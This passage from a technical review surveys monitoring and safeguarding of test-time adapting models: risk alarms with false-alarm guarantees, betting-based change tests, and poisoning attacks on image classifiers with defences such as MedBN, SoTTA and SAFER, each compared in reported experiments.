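Sampling corrections can use up most of that 8-point gap. With 1,000 labelled source examples and the team's settings, the margin on the original error is 4.3 points. If half of $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ goes to the estimate of the 5%, the margin on that estimate is another 3.5 points. That leaves only 0.2 points for uncertainty about the 35%, so the alarm would need a very long stream. With 10,000 labelled examples, the two margins would total 2.5 points and leave 5.5.

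For losses that can take intermediate values, the factor $\tau$ weakens the bound further. With $\tau = 0.5$, the same proportions would show only that the average loss is at least 0.15. The team therefore offers another test for such losses, which tracks how often the loss is high rather than its average. This test reacts sooner, but its result is harder to interpret because $\tau$ is set by the calibration procedure, not the user.

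### How quickly the alarm went off

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. SHOT combines pseudo-labels with a reward for varied predictions. The tolerance was 5 percentage points of error. In the Yearbook dataset, a model trained on photographs from 1930 to 1969 sorts portraits of American high-school students by gender. In FMoW-Time, a model trained on earlier years sorts satellite images from 2015 to 2017 by land use.

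| Test stream | Did the error pass the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | No | None |
| ImageNet, severe noise | Yes, immediately | In fewer than 25 batches, for every method |
| Yearbook, 1970–2013 | Yes | Raised for every method |
| FMoW-Time, 2015–2017 | No, though it rose steadily | None |

On the noisy images, 25 batches is 800 images. The monitor responded quickly here partly because the shift was large and present from the first batch, so no earlier good results lowered the average error.

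On another stream, the noise grew gradually from none to the most severe level. With Tent, the error took longer to pass the limit but still did. A monitor with all the labels raised the alarm first, and the label-free monitor raised it soon after. Using the uncertainty directly as the loss missed the violation in three of the four combinations of model and loss. The earlier method by Amoukou and colleagues gave a very loose bound for 0-1 loss, and its stricter assumption did not hold.

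The team also deliberately caused a collapse by running Tent on mildly noisy images with a learning rate of 0.1. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone wouldn't trigger the alarm. Within a few steps the model gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off shortly after the error passed the limit.

Uncertainty was a poor signal for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the final layer. They rescale that layer in a way that makes uncertainty more similar across inputs, so the threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The alarm failed to go off under severe noise. Measuring the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre gave a tighter bound. An operator would have to know about this weakness before deployment, because an alarm that hasn't gone off could mean either that the model is working well or that the signal is useless.

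### Confident mistakes

Assumption 1 can be true while the monitor misses a serious failure. Missed errors appear on the right-hand side of the inequality, so the more confident mistakes a model makes, the easier the assumption is to satisfy. The table shows three invented cases, each with a limit of 22% and a source false-positive share of 5%:

| Model's behaviour | Flagged | Correct but flagged | Wrong but not flagged | True error | Lower bound |
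|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain when wrong | 35% | 5% | 2% | 32% | 30% |
| Confident when wrong | 4% | 1% | 57% | 60% | −1% |
| Uncertain when right | 35% | 25% | 2% | 12% | 30% |

The confidently wrong model satisfies Assumption 1, since 1% is less than 5% + 57%. The bound of −1% is valid because the true error is higher, but a bound that low will never trigger an alarm. The model that is uncertain when right breaks the assumption, since 25% is more than 5% + 2%. This could happen if light haze lowered the model's confidence without changing its answers. The false-alarm guarantee then no longer applies, and the monitor may report a failure that hasn't occurred.

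The collapsed model was presumably also confident, but the monitor still caught it, probably because the threshold was refitted on labelled source images. A model that gives every image the same label is wrong on about 999 of 1,000 of these images. Flagging all of them gives an F1 score of 0.9995, so the refitted threshold is low enough to flag nearly everything, including the test images.

This protection works only when the damage also shows on the source data. Suppose a model still classifies clear images well but labels foggy buses "truck" with 95% confidence. The labelled clear images give no reason to lower the threshold, and the foggy buses have an uncertainty of only 0.05, so the monitor doesn't flag them.

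In the experiments, Assumption 1 held for the adapted models apart from slight violations early in some streams, such as FMoW-Time. Under severe noise, it failed throughout for the frozen model, whose threshold the procedure never refits. Schirmer and colleagues could check this only because they had labels for the test streams. They list detecting violations without labels as future work.

### Few false alarms, many missed failures

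The guarantee limits the chance of an alarm when the error is acceptable. It sets no minimum on the chance of an alarm when the error is too high, so an alarm that never sounds would meet it. The lower bound first replaces the true risk with a smaller quantity, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. Both steps prevent false alarms, but they also delay or prevent true ones.

Amoukou and colleagues first tested their monitor on shifts they created by withholding groups of data from training. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then trained models to predict income from US census data in one state and applied them to other states and years. In this test, 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. The team counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small.

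When missing a failure is worse than checking unnecessarily, Schirmer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee that limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to do this by starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any test finds a violation. If each test has a false-alarm chance of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps, or 1,000 steps for $\delta = 0.001$. A test that starts just before a failure has no long record of good results to dilute the evidence of that failure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in risk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests the current risk instead of the running average, using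 a betting method that needs labels.

### Adding a few labels

Even a few correct labels can reveal confident mistakes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one. A second model labels all the inputs, and the true labels correct its mistakes:

$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde r_U + \left(\hat r_L - \eta\,\tilde r_L\right)$$

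Here $\tilde r_U$ and $\tilde r_L$ are the monitored model's error rates on the unlabelled and labelled inputs, as judged by the second model, and $\hat r_L$ is the monitored model's true error rate on the labelled inputs. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the second model makes the same mistakes as the confidently wrong model in the table, and predicts an error of 4% on both samples. The true error on the labelled sample is 60%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 4 + (60 − 4) = 60%. The estimate is correct on average however poor the second model is, so this monitor doesn't need an assumption like Assumption 1. It does need labels that represent the current inputs. Biopsy results from flagged patients, for example, would not be representative.

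A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, so the alarm goes off sooner. A poor one can delay the alarm, because with $\eta = 1$ the estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which requires a larger safety margin. The method therefore adjusts $\eta$ using past data.

The team tested this on a fixed image classifier with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, while noise gradually increased. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm during the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that method, because they designed it for models that adapt and it works less well when the threshold stays fixed.

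The results were similar for a small language model answering questions that became harder from step 200. Its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using labels alone did so at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger second model, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with about step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

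In both tests, detection depended mostly on the true labels, and the second model shortened the delay by only 30 to 40 steps. One label per step was enough to detect a failure that the label-free monitor missed, but the image classifier still ran for about 160 steps, or 2,560 images, after its running risk passed the limit. More labels per step would shorten that delay.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with a similar monitor for batches of data, such as a week of user traffic. The monitor's false-alarm limit is approximate, and the approximation is good only if each batch has enough human labels.

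Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed models and left combining their method with test-time adaptation to future work. The labelled version of Schirmer and colleagues' test already allows the model to change, so an operator with a steady supply of representative labels could use it without relying on the model's confidence.

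## When the same signal drives the updates and checks them

An adapting system already computes a signal for its updates, such as the entropy of its predictions or the error of its latest forecast. Using the same signal to trigger an alarm takes almost no extra computation. But every update also changes the signal, so an operator may not know whether a rise or fall comes from the outside world or from the adaptation.

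### A test by betting

Two methods of this kind test for change by betting. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. Each observation multiplies the wealth by a factor, and the rule for calculating that factor must be fixed before the observation arrives. The bets must also be fair, meaning the factor averages 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the data depart from the expected pattern, good bets win more often than they lose and the wealth grows.

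Ville's inequality, which the confidence sequences in the previous section also use, limits how often this happens by chance. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 is $p$, then $20p \le 1$, so $p$ is at most 5%. In general, for wealth $W_t$,

$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

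The limit holds however long the game lasts.

### Matching entropy instead of minimising it

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use such a test to control adaptation. Their method, POEM, tries to bring the entropy of the model's predictions back to its original distribution. Before deployment, an engineer runs the frozen model on unlabelled images from the original conditions and records the entropies. For each test image, the method then does the following:

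1. Compute the entropy $Z$ of the adapted model's prediction, and the share $u$ of recorded entropies that are no higher. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the wealth by $1 + \epsilon(u - 0.5)$. The stake $\epsilon$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier images.
3. Compute an adjusted share $\tilde u = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon u^2 + (1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon)u$, and look up the recorded entropy $\tilde Z$ at that position.
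4. Take a gradient step on $\tfrac{1}{2}(Z - \tilde Z)^2$, which moves the model's entropy towards $\tilde Z$.
5. Adjust $\epsilon$ in the direction that would have won more on this image.

Suppose recent predictions have been unusually uncertain and $\epsilon$ has risen to 1. An image with $u = 0.9$ multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and gives $\tilde u = 0.855$, so the step lowers the entropy slightly. If recent predictions have been too confident and $\epsilon$ is −1, an image with $u = 0.1$ also multiplies the wealth by 1.4 but gives $\tilde u = 0.145$. The step then raises the entropy, whereas Tent would lower it in both cases.

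When the data have not shifted, no stake wins on average, so $\epsilon$ stays near zero. Then $\tilde u$ almost equals $u$ and the target almost equals the current entropy, so the gradient almost vanishes. On ordinary ImageNet images, a vision transformer's accuracy went from 84.52% to 84.48% and its calibration error stayed at about 1%. Its weights moved a squared distance of 0.32, compared with 4.35 under Tent and 0.86 under SAR. With a group-normalised ResNet-50, calibration error stayed at 2.4%, while Tent raised it to 8.9%. None of the methods changed accuracy much here, so the benefit was mainly in calibration.

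The full version of POEM also borrows EATA's approach of skipping high-entropy images and giving more weight to confident ones. The table gives average accuracy on the most severe ImageNet corruptions, with images arriving one at a time:

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 31.4% | 51.7% |
| Tent | 25.5% | 62.2% |
| SAR | 36.0% | 64.0% |
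| EATA | 38.6% | 64.1% |
| POEM without filter or weights | 32.5% | 60.6% |
| POEM | 38.9% | 67.4% |

With the transformer, POEM did best on all fifteen corruptions. With the ResNet-50, entropy matching alone gained only 1 point, and most of the improvement came from the filter and weights. POEM also did worse than the frozen ResNet-50 on four corruptions, including snow, where accuracy fell from 40.3% to 21.6%, and elastic distortion, where it fell from 18.6% to 9.1%. The argument that POEM leaves a healthy model alone applies only when the data has not shifted, so it does not rule out these losses.

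The betting test is very sensitive. When Bar and colleagues made the images slightly brighter, wealth reached about $10^{200}$ with a frozen ResNet-50, but with adaptation it grew much less and levelled off. They take the levelling off as a sign of success, because the entropies match the original ones again. But wealth would also level off if the model had the right spread of confidence and the wrong answers. A change in the mix of classes may also change the entropies, and POEM may then adapt a model that was working well.

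### Ranking each score against earlier ones

POEM needs entropies recorded in advance. A conformal test martingale, another betting test, can work without them by ranking each new score among the earlier scores in the same stream. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the newest of 100 scores is equally likely to have any rank. With $p$ as the share of scores at least as high as the new one, a fair bet multiplies the wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which is 5 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.71 at $p = 0.5$.

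Such a test detects changes in the stream whether or not they are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it can also miss harmful ones. If a shift is present from the first input, all the scores come from the same shifted distribution and remain exchangeable, so the wealth doesn't grow. Only a small fraction of their test runs detected a shift that began early in deployment and lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

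Part of the problem is that the reference set grows: after a change, new scores join it and make later ones look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a remedy that compares every score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for estimation error. But comparing every score with the same sample makes the ranks depend on one another, so *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) bases its bets on the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones. POEM uses a fixed reference set of 12,500 images in its ImageNet tests but makes neither correction, so its false-alarm limit is only approximate.

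### Forecasts that share 95 of 96 labels

Forecasting systems eventually receive the correct values, so they can use their errors both to update the forecasts and to raise an alarm. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues tested whether the alarm's guarantee still holds when the errors serve both purposes. They used three frozen forecasters (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five data streams: two of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity and traffic. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps.

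The adapter is a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive. It learns a scale and an offset for each of the 96 steps and applies them to the frozen model's forecast. The alarm's score is the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the filter predicts. A betting test ranks each score against the previous 250 and raises an alarm when the test's wealth reaches 20.

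The trouble is that successive forecasts overlap. A forecast made at hour 0 covers hours 1 to 96, and the next covers hours 2 to 97, so 95 of the 96 correct values are the same. One surprising hour enters 96 scores in a row. If the forecasts are perfect apart from independent noise, the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart is

$$\frac{96 - k}{96}$$

or 0.99 for neighbours, 0.5 at 48 steps and zero at 96. Such scores aren't exchangeable, because shuffling them would destroy the similarity between neighbours.

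When forecasts overlap, a single bad hour can lower the $p$ of several successive scores, and the betting test counts each one as new evidence. Suppose one large error gives seven successive scores a $p$ of 0.1. With the bet above, each score multiplies the wealth by 1.58, so the seven together raise it from 1 to 24.7. If the scores were independent, the probability of seven in a row at 0.1 or below would be one in ten million.

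Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where nothing changed. They ran 60 streams of 20,000 steps with the standard test, which ranks each score against all earlier ones and never resets the wealth. At the 5% level, Ville's inequality limits the average number of false alarms to 3 in 60 runs. With scores computed from the true noise level, the test gave false alarms in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh, independent noise, and in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared labels. The exact count depended on how the test broke ties. When the adapter was also learning, sharing labels raised the count from 1 or 2 runs to 54 or 55.

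Adaptation can also cause false alarms without any shared labels. In another simulation, the filter was still learning the noise level when monitoring began. Its average score rose gradually from about 90 to 96, which the test flagged as a change in the data in all 60 runs. When the warm-up was extended from 500 to 2,000 steps, no run raised an alarm.

### Spacing out the feedback

The simplest fix for overlap is to test only every 96th score, since those scores share no labels. The team proves that this restores the guarantee in the simulation if the true noise level is used. There is no such proof once the adapter is learning, because its state carries information from one score to the next.

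On the real streams, the standard test raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Raising the threshold from 20 to a million made no difference in the 90 runs where the team tried it. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since real weather and traffic change. But the test also raised an alarm without the adapter, when run on the frozen forecasters' errors, in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the team scaled each error by recent ones.

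When labels arrived 96 steps late, using only every 96th score cut the share of tests that raised an alarm from 67% to 4%. The comparison used the same number of consecutive scores, so the drop wasn't simply due to fewer checks. In a live system, however, most of the drop did come from checking fewer scores. Runs with an alarm fell from 45 out of 45 to 10, but alarms per thousand scores fell only from 4.0 to 3.3. Giving the adapter only every 96th set of labels as well reduced alarms further, but in 3 of the 15 combinations of forecaster and stream, the adapter's errors then grew out of control, even without an alarm.

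These results don't show that every alarm is unreliable. POEM uses no labels, and its image tests drew images at random, so they had no overlapping targets. But entropies from consecutive video frames could be dependent, much as overlapping targets are.

### How adaptation hides a lasting change

An adapter that works well removes the evidence that would trigger its own alarm. Han and colleagues shifted every label in the last 40% of each test stream by a fixed amount. On every stream except weather, the adapter's average score rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times its pre-shift level over the first 96 steps, then fell to between 0.2 and 1.2 times that level over the next 96. The frozen forecasters' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their pre-shift level for at least 2,000 steps.

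This undermines the remedy for overlap, because a test that uses only every 96th score gets at most one high score before the adapter has absorbed the change. The team tried a repeatedly restarting betting test on every 96th score, with an alarm when its wealth reaches 400. On the adapter's errors, the test raised no alarm within 960 steps of the change in any of 45 runs. On the frozen forecasters' errors, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. With a shift three times as large, it detected the shift in all 45 runs.

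A frozen copy therefore makes a better reference for the alarm than the adapted model. Some systems would need to compute an extra forecast for this, but this adapter already starts from the frozen forecast. The frozen copy's errors are still dependent, so the alarm has no proven limit on false alarms. Over the whole period after the change, a live version of the alarm went off in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 over the same period when nothing had changed. The typical delay was about 500 steps when labels arrived late.

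Silence from the adapter's own alarm isn't always a failure. With labels arriving 96 steps late, the adapter's error after the change was 0.17 to 0.70 times the frozen forecaster's on every stream except weather, so it had adjusted well. But an operator might still need to know that conditions had changed. If a faulty sensor had caused the shift, the adapter would have learned the fault, and the alarm still wouldn't have gone off.

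### When the response does the damage

An alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. In the original design, an alarm starts a 50-step recovery period with three changes meant to help the adapter adjust. The first multiplies the filter's uncertainty about its own corrections by four, so that it learns faster from the next errors. Han and colleagues call this a soft reset, although it doesn't restore any frozen values. The second raises the filter's expected amount of change tenfold, an increase that fades over the 50 steps. The third sets the filter's memory to about 20 forecasts.

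In tests that gave the adapter each forecast's labels immediately, the response to three extreme steps in the weather data caused runaway errors for TiRex and Chronos-2 in every run. The soft reset alone was enough to cause them. Removing it cut the number of runaway cases from 60 to 1 in 450 runs across all streams, most of which included deliberately corrupted labels.

Late labels made runaway errors rare with or without the soft reset, but the response still did harm. The table gives the mean squared error on the weather stream with labels 96 steps late, averaged over 20 runs for the adapters:

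| Version | TiRex | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecaster | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Adapter without an alarm | 0.29 | 5.75 | 0.52 |
| Adapter with alarm and full response | 0.52 | 8.74 | 1.63 |
| Same, without the soft reset | 0.32 | 2.33 | 0.32 |
| Same, and new alarms can't restart recovery | 0.36 | 2.89 | 0.36 |

The full response raised the error for all three forecasters. Removing the soft reset made the error lower than the adapter's without an alarm for two of them, but the frozen forecaster was better than every version. Preventing new alarms from restarting the recovery period brought no further improvement here.

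Blocking suspicious updates can also increase error. One version ignores or shrinks errors so large that they should occur in only 0.1% of steps, but it intervened in about 34% of steps on the real streams. After a large lasting change, it treated the new conditions as a series of outliers and learned too slowly. Its error was 3.3 times that of the unprotected adapter with late labels.

Even a better alarm doesn't determine the right response. Using the alarm based on frozen errors, the team tried two responses, each lasting 480 steps. One paused learning but kept using the adapter's corrections, and the other also switched to the frozen forecast. The table gives the typical change in error compared with the adapter alone, with late labels:

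| Cause of the alarm | Pause learning | Switch to frozen forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shift in corrupted labels | +10% | −30% |
| Lasting change in conditions | +3% | +99% |

Switching to the frozen forecast was the best response to corrupted labels and the worst response to a real change. The alarm doesn't distinguish the two cases, so an operator needs other information, such as a reading from a second sensor, to choose between the two responses.

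### Comparing the adapter with the frozen forecaster

All this protection is pointless if the adapter has nothing to offer. Its value depended almost entirely on when it received the correct values. The table covers the 15 combinations of forecaster and stream, without an alarm or injected errors:

| Feedback | Adapter beat frozen forecaster | Median change in error |
|---|---|---|
| All 96 values at once, when the forecast is made | 12 of 15 | −25% |
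| Each value as it arrives | 1 of 15 | +34% |
| All 96 values, 96 steps later | 0 of 15 | +60% |

The first kind of feedback is impossible in practice because it reveals the future. Under the two realistic kinds, the adapter lost 29 of 30 comparisons because it could no longer use a neighbouring value, which reveals most of the answer. In a separate analysis, a correction that used the value next to the one being forecast removed 84% to 95% of the frozen model's error on four of the streams, while corrections that used only past errors removed at most 23%. The adapter also lost partly because its filter forgot too quickly. Giving the filter a much longer memory reduced the median loss with late labels from 60% to 5%, but the adapter still lost in most combinations.

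The 29 losses are specific to this adapter. With labels arriving 96 steps late, ORCA, a published method that learns to predict a forecaster's errors, beat the frozen forecasters on all 12 combinations outside the weather stream. Its median reduction in error over all 15 combinations was 14%. The standard betting test still raised an alarm on ORCA's errors in all 45 runs, so useful adaptation doesn't make the test valid. The study covers only 96-step forecasts on five recorded streams, mostly with three runs per combination.

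The frozen forecast can also limit the damage without an alarm. Han and colleagues averaged the adapted and frozen forecasts, giving more weight to whichever had the lower total error so far. With late labels and no injected errors, the average's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen forecaster's and at worst 18% above it. After a lasting change, the average had 0.18 to 0.68 times the frozen forecaster's error on streams other than weather, keeping most of the adapter's advantage. On the weather stream, its error was 2% to 18% higher than the frozen forecaster's, while the adapter alone had 2 to 36 times the frozen forecaster's error. But the weights depend on the same labels as the updates, so if the labels are corrupted, the average favours whichever forecast fits the corrupted labels better.

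## Corrupted and malicious inputs in the test stream

Corrupted labels harm only systems that receive labels, but any adapting system can learn from bad inputs. A frozen model handles each input separately, so a corrupted image affects only the prediction for that image. If the model adapts, it can learn from the image and then make worse predictions on other people's inputs.

### How one input affects others

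*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways a bad input can affect predictions on other inputs. First, when a model recomputes its normalisation statistics, every image in the batch contributes to the mean and variance that rescale all the others. Second, a gradient step on a bad input changes parameters that the model uses for later inputs.

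Suppose ten images each contribute one value to a channel. Nine values are 1 and the tenth is 101. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 30, so normalisation turns each ordinary value into (1 − 11)/30 = −0.33, when it should be 0. This damage ends with the batch because the next batch gets fresh statistics, but damage to the weights lasts until later updates or a reset undo it.

Group or layer normalisation closes the first path but not the second.

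### Junk, unknown classes and attacks

Bad inputs can be accidental junk, such as static from a faulty sensor. They can also be clear pictures of things outside the model's list of classes, such as a flamingo on the road. Or someone may choose them to make the model worse for others, which researchers call poisoning.

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, compared all three on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They mixed in an equal number of extra images and measured accuracy only on the original ones:

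| Method | No extra images | Other objects | Handwritten digits | Malicious images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 52.1% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 70.9% | 36.0% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 80.0% |

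Random noise did Tent more harm than the attack did. This doesn't make malice the smaller threat, because an attacker can send junk too.

The method in the second row doesn't update its weights, so comparing it with Tent helps to separate damage through the batch averages from damage through weight updates. Noise made that method 23.6 points worse and Tent 28.9 points worse, so most of the damage from noise probably came through the batch averages. Handwritten digits made that method only 3.2 points worse but Tent 9.8 points worse, which suggests that this damage came mainly through the weight updates.

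EATA did worst with noise, although it filters out high-entropy inputs. The filter keeps those inputs out of the training loss but not out of the batch statistics. SoTTA stores 64 confident images, balanced across the predicted classes, and uses them for both the statistics and the weight updates. It also steers updates towards flat regions, as SAR does. Without that step, its accuracy was 58.9% with noise and 40.9% under attack. With that step but no image selection, it was 60.5% with noise and 83.4% under attack. Image selection therefore helped more against noise than against the attack, and the reverse was true of steering towards flat regions.

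Unknown objects that resemble the known ones are harder to exclude. On corrupted ImageNet images, SoTTA's accuracy was 39.8% with no extra images, 39.0% with added images of noise and 27.9% with added photographs of other objects. Poor image quality doesn't distinguish such objects, because they can appear in the same fog or blur as everything else, as *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out. A stricter filter has a drawback, because filters can wrongly discard many images of known classes, as *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) reports.

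A deployed system should also reject unknown objects instead of forcing them into a class. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested this on streams of corrupted images, half of them house numbers and half from CIFAR-10. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but its AUROC for ranking known images above unknown ones fell from 0.78 to 0.70. SoTTA had the highest accuracy, 86.3%, and the lowest AUROC, 0.68. UniEnt, which raises the entropy of inputs it judges to be unknown, reached 84.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.87. Ranking these methods only by accuracy on known classes would almost reverse their order by AUROC.

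### Replacing the mean with the median

In the example with ten values, the mean is 11 but the median is 1. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to protect the batch statistics, replacing the mean in each normalisation layer with the median. The paper proves that a single input can move a mean without limit, while the median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as malicious values make up less than half of the total.

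A shift within that range can still do harm. The median of the ordinary values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but adding four values of 1,000 moves it to 5, the largest ordinary value.

MedBN also protects only the centre, because it still computes the spread by averaging squared distances from the median and taking the square root. With nine values of 1 and one of 101, the spread is 31.6. An ordinary value of 2 would then become (2 − 1)/31.6 = 0.03, so the layer would almost erase the difference between 1 and 2. Park and colleagues tried using a median for the spread as well, which defended strongly but substantially lowered ordinary performance.

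The team tested attacks meant to force a chosen wrong label onto one particular image that the attacker had not altered. The table gives the share that succeeded against recomputed statistics, and the error without any attack:

| Dataset | Malicious share of batch | Success, mean | Success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
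| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

MedBN's protection weakens as the malicious share of the batch grows. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious and 38.3% of the time when 40% was.

MedBN helped less against attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible. Such an attack raised the error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 14.9% to 31.0% with the mean. With MedBN, the error under attack was 22.3%. When the attack continued through every batch, Tent's error was 35.7% with the mean and 25.8% with MedBN. Malicious images still contribute to the gradient when the median is used, so they can still affect the model's weights.

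### How serious is poisoning?

Early studies suggested that adaptation was very easy to sabotage. Wu and colleagues caused six adaptation methods to make errors on ordinary inputs. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) degraded four methods, in one case lowering accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. None of the four defences they tried was effective.

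Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that these studies gave attackers unrealistic access. Wu and colleagues' attacker could see the model's current weights and other users' inputs, while Cong and colleagues' could submit all the malicious inputs before normal use began. In the reassessment, the attacker knew only the original model, could not see other users' inputs and had to share the stream with them. The table gives the error on other users' CIFAR-10 images, with the worst result from seven kinds of attack:

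| Method | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work had suggested. This holds for CoTTA and ROID, but Tent still failed badly. On ImageNet, every method they tested stayed more accurate than the frozen model, even under attack.

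CoTTA may have done well partly because the test was short. Its averaged teacher only delays damage, so a longer attack could have a larger effect.

The team also added defences one after another to plain entropy minimisation and measured the error under their two strongest attacks. Without defences, the errors were 54.1% and 73.9%. An entropy filter reduced them to 46.2% and 35.9%. Then training the model to give consistent answers on altered copies of each image reduced them to 24.0% and 20.1%, and adding an averaged teacher brought both to about 20%.

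### Weighting altered copies by reliability

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, also use altered copies. Their method, SAFER, works around an existing adaptation method such as Tent:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each image. Each alteration includes some smoothing, which tends to weaken malicious changes to the pixels.
2. Run the original and the copies through the network, and measure how well the features of each version agree with those of the others across the batch.
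3. Discard the version that agrees least.
4. Average the remaining predictions, weighting each version $v$ by its agreement score $r_v$:

$$w_v = \frac{r_v}{\sum_u r_u}$$

5. Output this average, and use it for the adaptation step.

Suppose the original image agrees least, and the four copies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If their "truck" probabilities are 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the combined probability is 67%, whatever the network predicted for the original.

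The table gives average accuracy on PACS when none, half or all of the images are malicious:

| Method | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with a plain average of copies | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

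Compressing each image as a JPEG gave most of the benefit. Reliability weighting improved on a plain average by 3 points when every image was malicious, but by only 0.4 points when half were.

These scores include the malicious images, which the frozen model also often gets wrong, so the scores don't show how much SAFER protects other users. The test is also a poor match for MedBN, whose guarantee holds only when malicious values are in the minority.

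SAFER still lets inputs affect one another through both paths. It computes its agreement scores over the whole batch, so bad images can influence which version it discards for every image in the batch. It also needs five passes through the network for each image. Without any attack, it lowered Tent's accuracy on one set of artworks from 56.4% to 51.2%.

A more serious weakness appeared when Koziak and Guo tested an attacker who knew about the random alterations. SAFER's accuracy on the paintings in PACS fell to about 6% or 7%, compared with 73% under the ordinary attack. SAFER is therefore useful against attackers who don't know about it, but an operator can't assume that the defence will stay secret.

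### Which earlier safeguards still work?

**Confidence filters** are weak against an adversary. Accidental junk often makes a model uncertain, but Park and colleagues found that malicious images tended to have low entropy, meaning the model was confident about them. They made up 20% of each batch before filtering by ETA or SoTTA, and at least 15% of what remained afterwards. An alarm based on the model's uncertainty could miss the same images.

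**Distance limits** have a firmer basis. A hard bound on the weights holds whatever inputs arrive, but it doesn't cover recomputed statistics. An attacker may find the most harmful change within the bound, whereas accidental errors might push the weights in a harmless direction. Softer limits had mixed results in Su and colleagues' tests. EATA, which penalizes changes to the weights, reached 45.2% error, while ROID, which pulls the weights back towards their frozen values, stayed below 20%. ROID has other safeguards too, so the pull may not explain the whole difference.

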